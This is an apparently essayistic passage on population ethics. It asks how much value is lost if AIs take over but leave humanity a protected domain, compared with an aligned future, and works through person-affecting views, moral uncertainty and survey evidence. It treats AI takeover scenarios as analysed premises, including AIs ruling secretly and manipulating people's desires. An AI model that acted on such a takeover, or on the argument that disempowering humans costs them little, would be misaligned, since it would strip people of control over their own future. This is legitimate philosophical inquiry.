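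A defender can reply that the comparison between two outcomes depends on which other outcomes are available. When C is available, B is unjust to the ten billion, who could have had 100, and this injustice stops B from being better than A. EJT finds the injustice hard to see, since everyone in B has the same good life. Someone who gives a stranger £10 when they could have given £11 has hardly wronged them.

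Michael St Jules offers a different defence in the comments. Anyone who chose B would then have ten billion more people to consider, and for their sake would want to move on to C. Someone who foresees this should treat B as a route to C and compare only A with C. Existing people do equally well in A and C, so either is fine, and with a scratch added A would win. Thornley thinks this helps to show that choosing A is permissible, but not that B is no better than A. That seems right, because the defence depends on what people would choose after reaching B, and B could come about without anyone being able to move on to C.

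### Three answers for narrow views

Many philosophers would give up the claim about value but keep the claim about duty, that other things being equal we may create happy people but need not. Thornley argues in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* that the claim about duty is also false. The argument against narrow views uses a case called Expanded Non-Identity.

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
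|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | – |
| Bobby alone | – | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

Without the option "Both", narrow views would permit creating either child, as they do in the ordinary non-identity problem. When "Both" is available, they must imply one of three answers, and Thornley finds each very implausible.

**Amy alone is still permissible.** "Both" is better for Amy, adds only a good life, and leaves the two children equal, so it is hard to see what could justify leaving her at 1. A defender might say that "Both" harms Bobby, who could have had 100. But that is a reason to create Bobby alone. Creating Amy alone does nothing for Bobby, because then he never exists.

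**If Both is permissible**, we may lower Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 so that Amy can have a mediocre life. The total view forbids this, because total welfare would be 20 instead of 100. A narrow view that permits it therefore lets us make someone worse off to create someone else even where the total view does not. The argument also works if Bobby's 100 is any larger number. A defender can say that Bobby need not have existed, because Amy alone was an option. Thornley replies that the chance to have created someone else doesn't excuse making Bobby's life much worse.

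**Only Bobby alone is permissible.** Adding "Both" to the options then makes it wrong to create Amy alone, even though "Both" is itself wrong. Thornley compares this to an anecdote about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie when the choice was apple or blueberry. When the waiter told him there was also cherry, Morgenbesser switched to blueberry.

The anecdote is funny because cherry pie gives nobody a reason to prefer blueberry to apple. A narrow view does give a reason for the change, because Amy could now have had 10 and so has a complaint if she gets 1. But this complaint does her no good, since an option that would have improved her life has made it wrong to create her at all, even though she would have been glad to exist.

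Complaints like Amy's can also make it wrong to create anyone, as they did on Meacham's view. Thornley gives the example of twins, because their parents could always have made either one slightly happier by favouring that twin.

The last of the three answers looks the easiest to accept. Meacham and others already hold that a further option can change how two outcomes compare, and a theory could count Amy's complaint only in some cases. The trilemma is also unlikely to arise between the aligned outcome and the domain, because it requires the same child to exist under several options. Apart from stored embryos, almost nobody conceived after an AI takeover would meet that condition. This limits the trilemma's practical importance, but giving the wrong answer about Amy and Bobby is still a serious problem for a theory.

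### Two choices in a row

Wide views avoid the trilemma because they require creating Bobby instead of Amy from the start. Thornley's objection to them, Two-Shot Non-Identity, involves two separate choices. We first decide whether to create Amy at 1, and once that decision is final, we decide whether to create Bobby at 100. Every person-affecting view permits either option in each choice taken on its own. But someone who creates Amy and then declines to create Bobby produces the same outcome that wide views forbid when both options are available in a single choice.

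A permissive wide view allows the sequence. Thornley objects with a case involving two levers. Pulling the left lever creates Amy, and pulling the right one prevents Bobby's existence. On this view, we may pull the left lever and then the right. But if someone ties the levers together, so that we must pull both or neither, pulling both becomes wrong. It is strange that tying the levers together should make this difference, since the children's lives are the same either way.

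A restrictive wide view forbids the sequence, so whether someone may have a child depends on the distant past. Suppose a friend asks whether to have a baby. If she already had a child whose life is worse than the baby's would be, the view requires her to have the baby. If she once declined to have a child who would have been happier than the baby, the view forbids her from having the baby, however wonderful its life would be.

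An intermediate view might forbid the sequence only if the parent foresaw the second choice, or intended all along to decline it. Thornley has a short proof that no such adjustment removes the problem:

1. On any wide view, pulling both levers is wrong when they are tied together.
2. If the rope doesn't matter, pulling both is also wrong when they are separate, so anyone who has pulled the left lever must not pull the right one.
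3. If past choices don't matter, nobody may pull the right lever, whatever they did with the left.
4. Pulling the right lever is declining to create Bobby, so everyone must create Bobby.

This conclusion contradicts the claim that we need not create happy people, so a wide view must hold that either the rope or the past matters morally. It is also hard to say to whom we would owe a duty to create Bobby. Amy already exists by the time of the second choice, and creating Bobby makes no difference to her. If we owe the duty to Bobby, it should apply whether or not Amy exists.

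A similar sequence would affect the score of the protected domain. In the earlier calculation on Meacham's view, the domain's 10¹⁰ later people each fell 20 points short of a counterpart in the aligned future, which accounted for five-sixths of the harm. Suppose instead that humanity settles for the domain and has these children, and a century later the AIs offer room for 10¹⁰ different people at 100 points each. Refusing would make nobody in the domain worse off. A permissive wide view allows humanity to refuse, so most of the domain's harm disappears because the choice came in two parts. A restrictive view that held people to their ancestors' choices would require them to accept, although it would let humanity refuse the same offer if it had had no children in the domain.

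Olle Risberg suggested in reply to Thornley that the verdict may change because tying the levers together removes two options, creating both children and creating neither. But then creating Amy alone should be permissible whenever all four options are available. If each option had its own button, someone could permissibly press Amy's even though they could press Bobby's instead. Permitting this fits the definition of a wide view but defeats the purpose of holding one.

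St Jules compares the parent to a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver who can read faces will take the traveller to town only if the traveller really will pay $100 on arrival, so the traveller has to bind himself in advance to pay. Likewise, a parent who creates Amy should first bind herself to creating Bobby as well. If she didn't, she made her mistake then, and she is now free to decide either way because she can no longer create Bobby instead of Amy. EJT answers that binding himself is good for the traveller, but it is unclear who would benefit from the parent binding herself. St Jules replies that the result is better on a wide view and need not be better for Amy or Bobby. He accepts that the rope matters and doesn't find this very objectionable.

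Gloor, too, defends an intermediate view. He thinks creating Amy alone is wrong when a parent could easily have done otherwise, because it shows that the parent gave no thought to the interests of possible people. But he thinks a woman of 20 who wants a child need not wait fifteen years for a technology that would make the child happier.

These replies make the dependence on rope and history look less arbitrary, but they explain it by the standards of a theory or the attitudes of a parent, whereas the original appeal of person-affecting ethics was that wrong acts are bad for somebody. Still, if Thornley's argument succeeds, it establishes only that we must create happy people when all else is equal, not how much existing people should give up to do so.

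### Why neutral lives do not drop out of the sum

The simple argument for ranking the domain close to the aligned outcome assumes that we can leave out extra people and compare what remains. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, argues that we can't, even if adding a person is neutral in value.

Broome finds it intuitive that adding a person is neutral over a wide range of welfare levels. But "neutral" can't mean that adding the person leaves the world exactly as good as before. If that were true of adding a girl at level 60 and of adding the same girl at level 70, the two worlds that contain her would be equally good. Yet the world where she is at 70 is better for her and no worse for anyone else.

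The alternative is to treat the worlds with and without her as incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. This has a surprising effect when applied to AI outcomes. In the table, the later people in the aligned outcome have 50 each, and a third outcome gives everyone the same.

| Outcome | Each existing person | Each of 10¹⁵ later people |
|---|---|---|
| Protected domain | 95 | – |
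| Aligned outcome | 100 | 50 |
| Equal outcome | 95 | 95 |

The equal outcome is better than the aligned one, since it contains the same people, with far more welfare and no inequality. But it is not better than the domain, because existing people have 95 in both and it adds only neutral lives. If the aligned outcome were better than the domain, the equal outcome would be too, which we have just ruled out. So the aligned outcome is not better than the domain, even though it gives every existing person five more points and everyone else a good life.

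The neutral lives have cancelled a real loss of 4 × 10¹⁰ points. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy". His own example is global warming, which he expects to kill tens of millions of people but also to change the size of the population for as long as humanity lasts. If those changes are neutral in the greedy sense, they could cancel the badness of the deaths, and global warming might not be bad overall. He considers this absurd and concludes that at most one level of welfare is neutral, so that adding anyone above it makes the world better and adding anyone below it makes the world worse.

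A single neutral level could put the domain close in value to the aligned outcome only by an extraordinary coincidence. The usual figures put 10¹⁵ later people at 100 in the aligned outcome. If the neutral level is exactly 100, they add nothing and the share of value kept is 95 percent. If it is 99.9, each adds a tenth of a point and the share drops to 0.75 percent. If it is 100.1, the aligned outcome is far worse than everyone dying at once and leaving the universe empty.

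Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, defends the greedy version. He takes the intuition to be that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, which leaves room for the addition to affect how other changes add up. It would be odd for the addition to cancel anything if "neutral" meant that it made no change in value, but the intuition is weaker than that. Rabinowicz also points out that Broome's own theory has a similar result, because Broome thinks it is vague where the single neutral level lies, which makes it indeterminate whether many large changes are good or bad.

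Mogensen (2023) explains in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* why a defender of the asymmetry might welcome greedy neutrality. If good lives can cancel the badness of miserable ones, a future that contains both need not be worse than extinction. But good lives can also cancel gains, so it becomes hard to say that survival is better than extinction even when there are other reasons to want it.

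Frick has more recently tried to avoid such results by letting the comparison of two outcomes depend on which other outcomes are available. Mogensen objects that outcomes can also arise without anyone choosing them, and that it would be odd if they compared differently in those cases. An AI takeover could easily happen without anyone choosing it.

On Rabinowicz's account of value, two things are "on a par" when it is permissible to prefer either one. If this describes the domain and the aligned outcome, nobody is making a mistake by preferring the domain, but it doesn't follow that the two are nearly equal in value. If later people had only 1 each in the aligned outcome, the same steps would show that a domain in which existing people had 2 instead of 95 was no worse than an aligned outcome in which existing people had 100. Rabinowicz admits that such arguments are less compelling when they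 compare many small gains with a few large losses. Still, if the verdict can be the same whether existing people have 95 or 2, it doesn't depend on how well they do, which is what the simple argument was all about.

### A small weight for possible people

In *QB*, Chappell (2024) writes that both the total view and a strict person-affecting view seem extreme. The total view seems to imply, wrongly, that resolving to have an extra child of one's own is a substitute for rescuing a drowning child. A narrow person-affecting view treats a future utopia as no better than a barren rock. It would also allow everyone alive today to be sterilised and to use up the planet if that made them happier.

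Chappell proposes a hybrid view, on which we have strong reasons to care about particular people who will exist whatever we choose, and weaker, impersonal reasons to bring further good lives into existence. The weaker reasons can still add up to a great deal when enough lives are at stake.

To apply this to the domain, suppose a point of welfare for an extra person counts for a fraction w of a point for an existing person. With the usual figures, the aligned outcome is worth 8 × 10¹¹ + (w × 10¹⁷), and the domain is worth 7.6 × 10¹¹. The table leaves out people born later in the domain, who are too few to matter here.

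| Weight of an extra person's welfare | Share of value kept |
|---|---|
| Zero | 95% |
| 1 in 100 million | 94.9% |
| 1 in a million | 84% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 42% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08% |

The share falls below half once the weight exceeds about 1 in 140,000. Even this figure assumes a small future. If ten billion people lived around each of the 4 × 10²⁰ reachable stars, 4 × 10³⁰ people would be alive at one time, and the share would be half at a weight of about 2 × 10⁻²¹. Maya's finger is an easier case. With only 10¹⁵ people at stake, she should accept a loss of a thousandth of a point if the weight is above 10⁻²⁰.

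Someone could accept impersonal reasons and still rank the outcomes close together by capping the total weight of those reasons. If extra lives could never contribute more than a tenth of what existing people's welfare contributes, the domain would keep at least 86 percent. But such a cap needs its own justification, and on Chappell's account more good lives give us a stronger reason.

Many people deny that future lives have value because they fear that recognizing this value would create a duty to have children. Chappell thinks this fear is unfounded, because the lives of people with kidney failure have value, yet nobody has to donate a kidney, and pregnancy demands even more of a person's body. A couple may therefore remain childless even if a happy child would add value to the world, but this reasoning gives Maya much less of an excuse.

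Jakob Lohmar, commenting on Chappell's essay, doubts that the intuition behind the hybrid is stable. Given a choice between doubling a happy person's happiness and creating a second, equally happy person, he finds it right to create the second person. If he is correct, the weight should be close to one. Most people would probably set it well below that, but to keep the domain near 95 percent they would need a weight below one in several million, which is hard to distinguish from denying that future happiness matters.

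### One voice among several

A person might also be unsure which theory is true. The most direct way to handle this is to weight each theory's verdict by one's confidence in it and add the results. Suppose someone is 99 percent confident that only existing people count and gives the total view the other 1 percent. If a point of an existing person's welfare is worth the same on both theories, the calculation is the same as for the hybrid view with a weight of 1 in 100, and the domain keeps 0.08 percent of the value. For the domain to keep even half, the person would have to be more than 99.999 percent confident in the person-affecting view.

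A point may not be worth the same on both theories. One could instead give the theories equal influence by treating the gap between everyone's death and the aligned outcome as the same size on both. The share is then roughly the probability of the person-affecting view multiplied by 95 percent, which gives 94 percent for the same person and 47.5 percent for someone evenly divided between the theories. The choice of scale therefore matters far more than moderate differences in confidence, and neither theory determines which scale to use. As Mogensen notes, some philosophers deny that uncertainty about moral theories affects what we ought to choose.

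Bostrom compares the person-affecting stance to one party in a parliament, which suggests a less mechanical approach, and Gloor also mentions a moral parliament as a way to compromise. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain. In Maya's case, they would easily agree that she should scratch her finger, because the total view's delegates would offer almost any concession for it and the person-affecting delegates would lose almost nothing by agreeing.

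A gamble with everyone's life would be much harder to settle. The total view's delegates would give up a guaranteed domain for a tiny chance of the aligned outcome, while the person-affecting delegates would demand a very high chance. But they could still make a deal about what to do inside the domain. The total view's delegates might agree not to gamble with existing people's lives if humanity promised to bargain with the AIs for more stars and fill them with new people, as long as this took little from anyone already alive.

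## What existing people say they want

The usual figures give each existing person 95 points in the protected domain and 100 in the aligned outcome, but they don't specify what makes a life go well. On an experience-based account, welfare depends only on how a life feels to the person living it, so someone who is healthy and content in the domain has lost little. On a desire-based account, people fare well when they get what they want. A woman who wants humanity to settle the galaxies, or to govern itself, therefore loses something in the domain even if she enjoys every day there.

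Such losses count on a person-affecting view because they fall on people who already exist, but they are limited in a way that losses on the total view are not. Suppose every existing person wants humanity to have the galaxies, and getting this would add 10 points to each of their lives. The domain's share then drops from 95 to 86 percent (95 ÷ 110), whether the galaxies would hold 10¹⁵ people or 10³⁰. For the share to fall to half, the wish would have to be worth 90 points to each person, nearly as much as everything else in their life. Anyone who cared that much would trade a guaranteed domain for a coin toss between the aligned outcome and everyone's immediate death.

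### Wishes that a count of years leaves out

In reply to Kulveit's complaint about preferences, Bostrom agreed that people care about their children, the world's survival and living in a world they understand. But he doubted that all of these wishes count against building superintelligence quickly.

Bostrom argues in the paper that the effects of caring about family roughly cancel out. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who can afford to wait, while her grandchildren might want an earlier one for her sake. He told Kulveit that the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of how timing affects existential risk. As for understanding, he pointed out that people already don't understand most of the technology they use, and that even highly educated people don't know the most basic facts about the universe. AI could explain things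 better and perhaps improve people's ability to follow the explanations.

These replies concern when to build superintelligence, so they only partly apply to a comparison between the domain and the aligned outcome. Of the three wishes, the wish for understanding is the most likely to go unmet in the domain. AIs would cause nearly everything that happened in the universe, and AIs that merely tolerate people would have less reason to explain their actions than AIs that serve people, so they might not do it. Still, someone who mainly wants to understand their own work, town and family could do so in either outcome.

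### Whether present lives need future generations

In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Scheffler (2012) asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. (By "afterlife" he means other people living on after one's own death.) He expects that few readers would be indifferent to this just because they would already be dead. If he is right, people care about more than their own experiences.

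He also thinks the news would weaken people's motivation while they were still alive. Projects seem especially vulnerable if they may succeed only in the distant future or if they are valuable because they will benefit many people over a long time, and cancer research meets both conditions.

In Scheffler's asteroid scenario, the reader's loved ones die, which could explain much of the reader's dismay. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people live out their lives but nobody can have children. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), he conjectures that people in worlds like these would stop valuing many of their activities, lose their emotional attachment to them and give them up.

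If the conjecture is true, a domain whose people could not have children would be bad for them in a way that counting their healthy years would miss. But a domain with descendants gives people most of what Scheffler thinks they need. He writes in NYU Law Magazine that people must be able to believe humanity will survive, "at least for a good long time", and the Sun will shine for billions more years. A teacher, a novelist or a campaigner for better hospitals could still expect later generations to benefit from their work. Cancer researchers might find their work pointless if the AIs already had a cure, but aligned AI would also make their work unnecessary.

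Scheffler goes further and claims that the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival. His evidence is that people accept their mortality calmly but would find universal infertility catastrophic. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, replies with the example of a traveller crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. The traveller can lose the apples and survive on the oranges, but losing the oranges as well is fatal. This doesn't show that the oranges matter more, because the traveller could have lost them first. Similarly, people in James's novel have neither very long lives nor successors, and their despair may come from lacking both.

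Hiller suspects that most people would choose indefinitely long lives for the present generation over an indefinite succession of new generations, though he stresses that this is an empirical question. If he is right, even a childless domain might be tolerable with life extension. A domain with ordinary lifespans and descendants resembles today's world, which few people regard as a catastrophe.

None of this gives existing people much of a stake in other galaxies. The conjecture is about whether anyone comes after us, and it would be surprising if a nurse's work lost its meaning because nobody would ever live in Andromeda. Someone who has devoted their career to settling space does have a stake, since the domain ends that project for good.

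### Living by the AIs' permission

Suppose the AIs keep their rule secret. A mayor in the domain believes that elected governments decide how people live, and she is proud of her part in it. In fact the AIs would overrule any decision they disliked, but they have never disliked one.

On an experience-based account, the mayor has lost nothing. Scheffler's asteroid counts against that account, as does Robert Nozick's experience machine, which Scheffler cites. The machine would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. The mayor wants her people to govern themselves, not just to feel that they do, so on a desire-based account she is worse off than she thinks.

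However, a desire-based account needs some limit, or almost anything could affect how well a life goes. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a serious illness and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger does recover, long after Parfit has forgotten the meeting. It is hard to believe that this makes Parfit's life go better. One common response is to count only desires about one's own life. The mayor's desire counts because governing is her life's work, but a passing wish for humans to own distant galaxies probably does not.

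How much self-government people would lose also depends on how much they would have in the aligned outcome. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests in a note that if humanity has a future, it will live under superintelligent governance whether or not AIs take over. It also argues that such governance need not be coercive. Physical laws fix every detail of what people do, yet nobody feels that physics overrides their will, and a superintelligence could likewise let weaker minds make their own decisions and live with the consequences.

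The comparison with physics seems less apt for rulers who have aims of their own and could change their minds. In the aligned outcome, the superintelligence serves people's interests, so it is at least meant to answer to them. In the domain, people's freedom depends on AIs that owe them nothing. Many people under colonial rule wanted independence for a similar reason, not only because they expected to be richer. But each of them wanted something that one person can barely influence. Even in the aligned outcome, one voter in eight billion has almost no say over humanity's course, so the domain is mainly a loss for people who care about what humanity does together.

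Desires can also adapt. Someone born in the domain might never think of wanting more, and AIs could talk the older generation out of wanting it. On a simple desire-based account, there would then be no loss, which is a reason to count only the desires people would have without manipulation. To measure how much people mind living under AIs that nobody can remove, a survey would have to describe that life as safe and comfortable. Asking only how much they worry about losing control to AI would also measure their fear of being killed by it.

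### Surveys about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the gap was bigger between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Choosing the gap between the second and third means judging extinction uniquely bad, presumably because it also ends humanity's future.

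Participants saw different versions of the question. Some read that the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. Others were reminded to consider the long-term consequences, and a third group was told that survivors' descendants would enjoy a very long future, better than today in every way. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad among those who ranked the outcomes as expected. The British sample had 1,251 people and the American one 855.

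| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe sterilises people | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

The American result for sterilisation was not clearly different from the 19 percent in the basic version. People devoted to reducing existential risk also answered the basic version. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad, so the question does seem to detect concern for the long-term future.

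The bottom row suggests that people care a great deal about a wonderful future once they think about it, but it does not clearly favor the aligned outcome, because a protected domain with descendants could almost exactly match the future that Schubert and colleagues described. That future has no war, crime or depression, and after the 80 percent catastrophe the population recovers only to its original size. The description does not mention other stars.

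More recent surveys found similar attitudes in the United States and China. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) report in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that 69 percent of 185 American and 70 percent of 143 Chinese participants thought extinction within a century would be bad. Between a fifth and a quarter of each group called it neither good nor bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. The AI outcomes considered here avoid that pain and preserve what humanity has already achieved, though they limit how many future generations there can be.

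People's answers also depend on whether they have to weigh extinction risk against other issues. Coleman and colleagues found that 63 percent of the 185 Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. When a separate group of 251 ranked it against seven other issues, it came behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Readers of Bostrom's paper disagreed about whether people's behaviour shows strong concern for the distant future. One argued that falling birth rates and the neglect of climate change suggest it doesn't. Oliver Habryka replied that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries, and predicted that almost any politician would call universal infertility extremely catastrophic, even if everyone alive stayed happy. Both could be right, since people may dread the end of humanity without caring much how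 large its population becomes.

### Surveys about adding happy people

Defenders of person-affecting views often say it is intuitive that creating a happy person is neutral. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, tested whether ordinary people agree. They asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad, and then to rate the effect of adding one extremely happy person. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no change, the average answer was 5.1. Ratings for adding one extremely unhappy person averaged 3.1, about as far below the midpoint. A study with 369 other participants found the same symmetry for an empty world and for one that already held ten billion people.

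These answers fit neither neutrality nor the asymmetry. But participants in a further study didn't want as many happy people as possible. Caviola and colleagues described two equally happy civilisations, one ten times larger than the other, and asked participants which they would prefer to come into existence. On average, participants favoured 10,000 people over 1,000, with a rating of 5.1. The rating fell to 4.3 for ten million against one million, a weaker preference for the larger civilisation, and to 3.7 for ten billion against one billion, a preference for the smaller one. Participants' median ideal size for a civilisation was 1.5 million people.

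That probably should not be taken literally, though if it were, the domain's smaller population would be an advantage. Some participants mentioned overcrowding in their comments even though the researchers had told them there would be several Earth-like planets and no overcrowding. The question also left open whether other humans lived elsewhere.

Stijn Bruers, in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical*, has only weak confidence that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry, because their answers may depend on which populations they can choose from. This is a serious worry because several theories meant to rescue person-affecting ethics also make the verdict depend on the available options.

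The results weaken the claim that everyone starts out thinking that adding a happy person to the world is neutral, but they can't show which theory is true. Participants in the same series of studies preferred to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average welfare, and almost no moral philosopher would accept that judgment just because most participants shared it. The answers also reveal little about participants' own welfare, because someone can think the world would be better with another happy person in it without being worse off if that person never exists.

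### Wanting a much longer life

In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked about 2,000 American adults whether they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120. Fifty-six percent said no and 38 percent said yes. If the majority meant it, they would lose little from AI outcomes without life extension, on a desire-based account of well-being.

These respondents might not stick to that answer. About two-thirds of them thought most other people would want the treatments, so some may have been reluctant to admit to wanting them. Bostrom notes that people sometimes adjust what they say to fit social norms or misjudge their own interests. People may also picture the extra decades as frail and lonely.

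Bostrom cites a study of elderly hospital patients, who were much closer to death. In *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) interviewed 414 patients at four academic medical centres. Most would give up very little of their remaining time for excellent health.

These answers don't directly measure how much the patients valued living longer. Someone who would give up one month in twelve for excellent health values a year in their present health as much as eleven months in excellent health, but they could give that answer whether they valued another year a great deal or only a little. Another finding, which Tsevat described in the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, is better evidence. The patients who refused to trade time for health were also more likely to want resuscitation and other measures to prolong their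 lives.

Tsevat attributed the reluctance to trade to adaptation. People often get used to illnesses they once thought unbearable, and many patients with HIV or AIDS also declined to give up time, even as their disease progressed. The same could happen in the domain. If its inhabitants said they were satisfied, that would be good evidence that their lives felt good, but weaker evidence that they had lost nothing they once wanted.

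*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* offers evidence from behaviour instead. Hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them, even though it already offers a chance of a very long life. Nesov infers that few people take seriously the argument, made by some, that superintelligence should come soon because it might save those now living from old age.

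Readers gave other reasons for declining cryonics. One pointed out that scientists cannot yet revive a frozen mouse, and doubted that anyone would keep the freezers going through a period of upheaval. They also would not care about being rebuilt as someone with similar memories but a different stream of consciousness. Nesov answered that future technology would need only enough information to reconstruct the mind, and that the storage vessels run on liquid nitrogen, which staff need to top up only every few days. Even if Nesov is right, the reader's objections show that people can turn down cryonics because they doubt it will work, or doubt that the person who wakes up will be them.

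Impatience would also explain why people refuse cryonics. Suppose a man will die in 40 years, and cryonics has a 1 percent chance of giving him the 1,400 years in Bostrom's lifespan model. If every year counts equally, that chance is worth 14 years to him, and he should be willing to pay a great deal for it. With 3 percent yearly discounting, it is worth about five weeks. People who refuse because they discount the future so heavily would also lose much less in the domain without life extension. People who refuse because they expect cryonics to fail might still badly want the centuries that aligned AI could give them.
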